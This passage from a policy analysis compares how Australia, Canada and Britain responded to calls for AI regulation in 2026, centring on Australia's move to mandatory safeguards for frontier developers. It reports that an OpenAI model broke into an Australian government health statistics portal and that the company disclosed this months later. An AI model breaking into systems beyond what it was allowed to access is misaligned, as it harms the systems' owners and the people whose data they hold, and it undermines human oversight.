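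In June, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health statistics portal without ministers knowing. OpenAI told them only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a law with a regulator to enforce it. Companies developing the most powerful models would have to allow independent evaluations, maintain security throughout development and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety plans (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

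Some of the guardrails have therefore returned, but as duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models. Husic's version concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Albanese also promised part of what PauseAI's petitioners had asked for 14 months earlier. They wanted models to have to pass an evaluation, but he has promised only that companies must allow one. A company could still release a model that failed, unless the law gives the regulator power to stop it.

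The breach is by far the best explanation for the new duties. Ministers had rejected compulsory evaluations in December 2025, but they adopted them soon after learning of the breach and presented the plan as their response to it. The breach does not explain Albanese's decision in July to legislate on AI more generally. Public anger over data centres and copyright is a likely cause.

### Whether the institutions made a difference

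Electoral rules explain little of the difference between Canada and Australia. Albanese could promise a regulator because he led the government, and neither compulsory voting nor the Senate forced him to. Carney and Andy Burnham had similar power over legislation but chose to focus on international agreements. An intrusion into a government health system probably made a domestic law seem more urgent to Albanese than warnings about future models made it seem to Carney and Burnham.

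In Canada, party discipline and an opposition-led committee helped campaigners reach the third of the four steps, public action. The Bloc signed collectively, which added about 20 names, and the ethics committee heard advocates of a ban in public for several hours. Neither appears to have changed any of the ministers' decisions.

The elected Senate may matter most once Australia's bill arrives. Labor already had to negotiate there over a digital duty of care, which would make online companies responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. The talks ended in a deal on 24 November, according to the live blog *Bowen says transition away from fossil fuels "is happening"* (Remeikis, 2026). If the Greens hold out for a regulator that can block a dangerous model, Labor will have to concede something or turn to the opposition for votes. British peers could also ask for a regulator with that power,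 but MPs could vote the proposal down.
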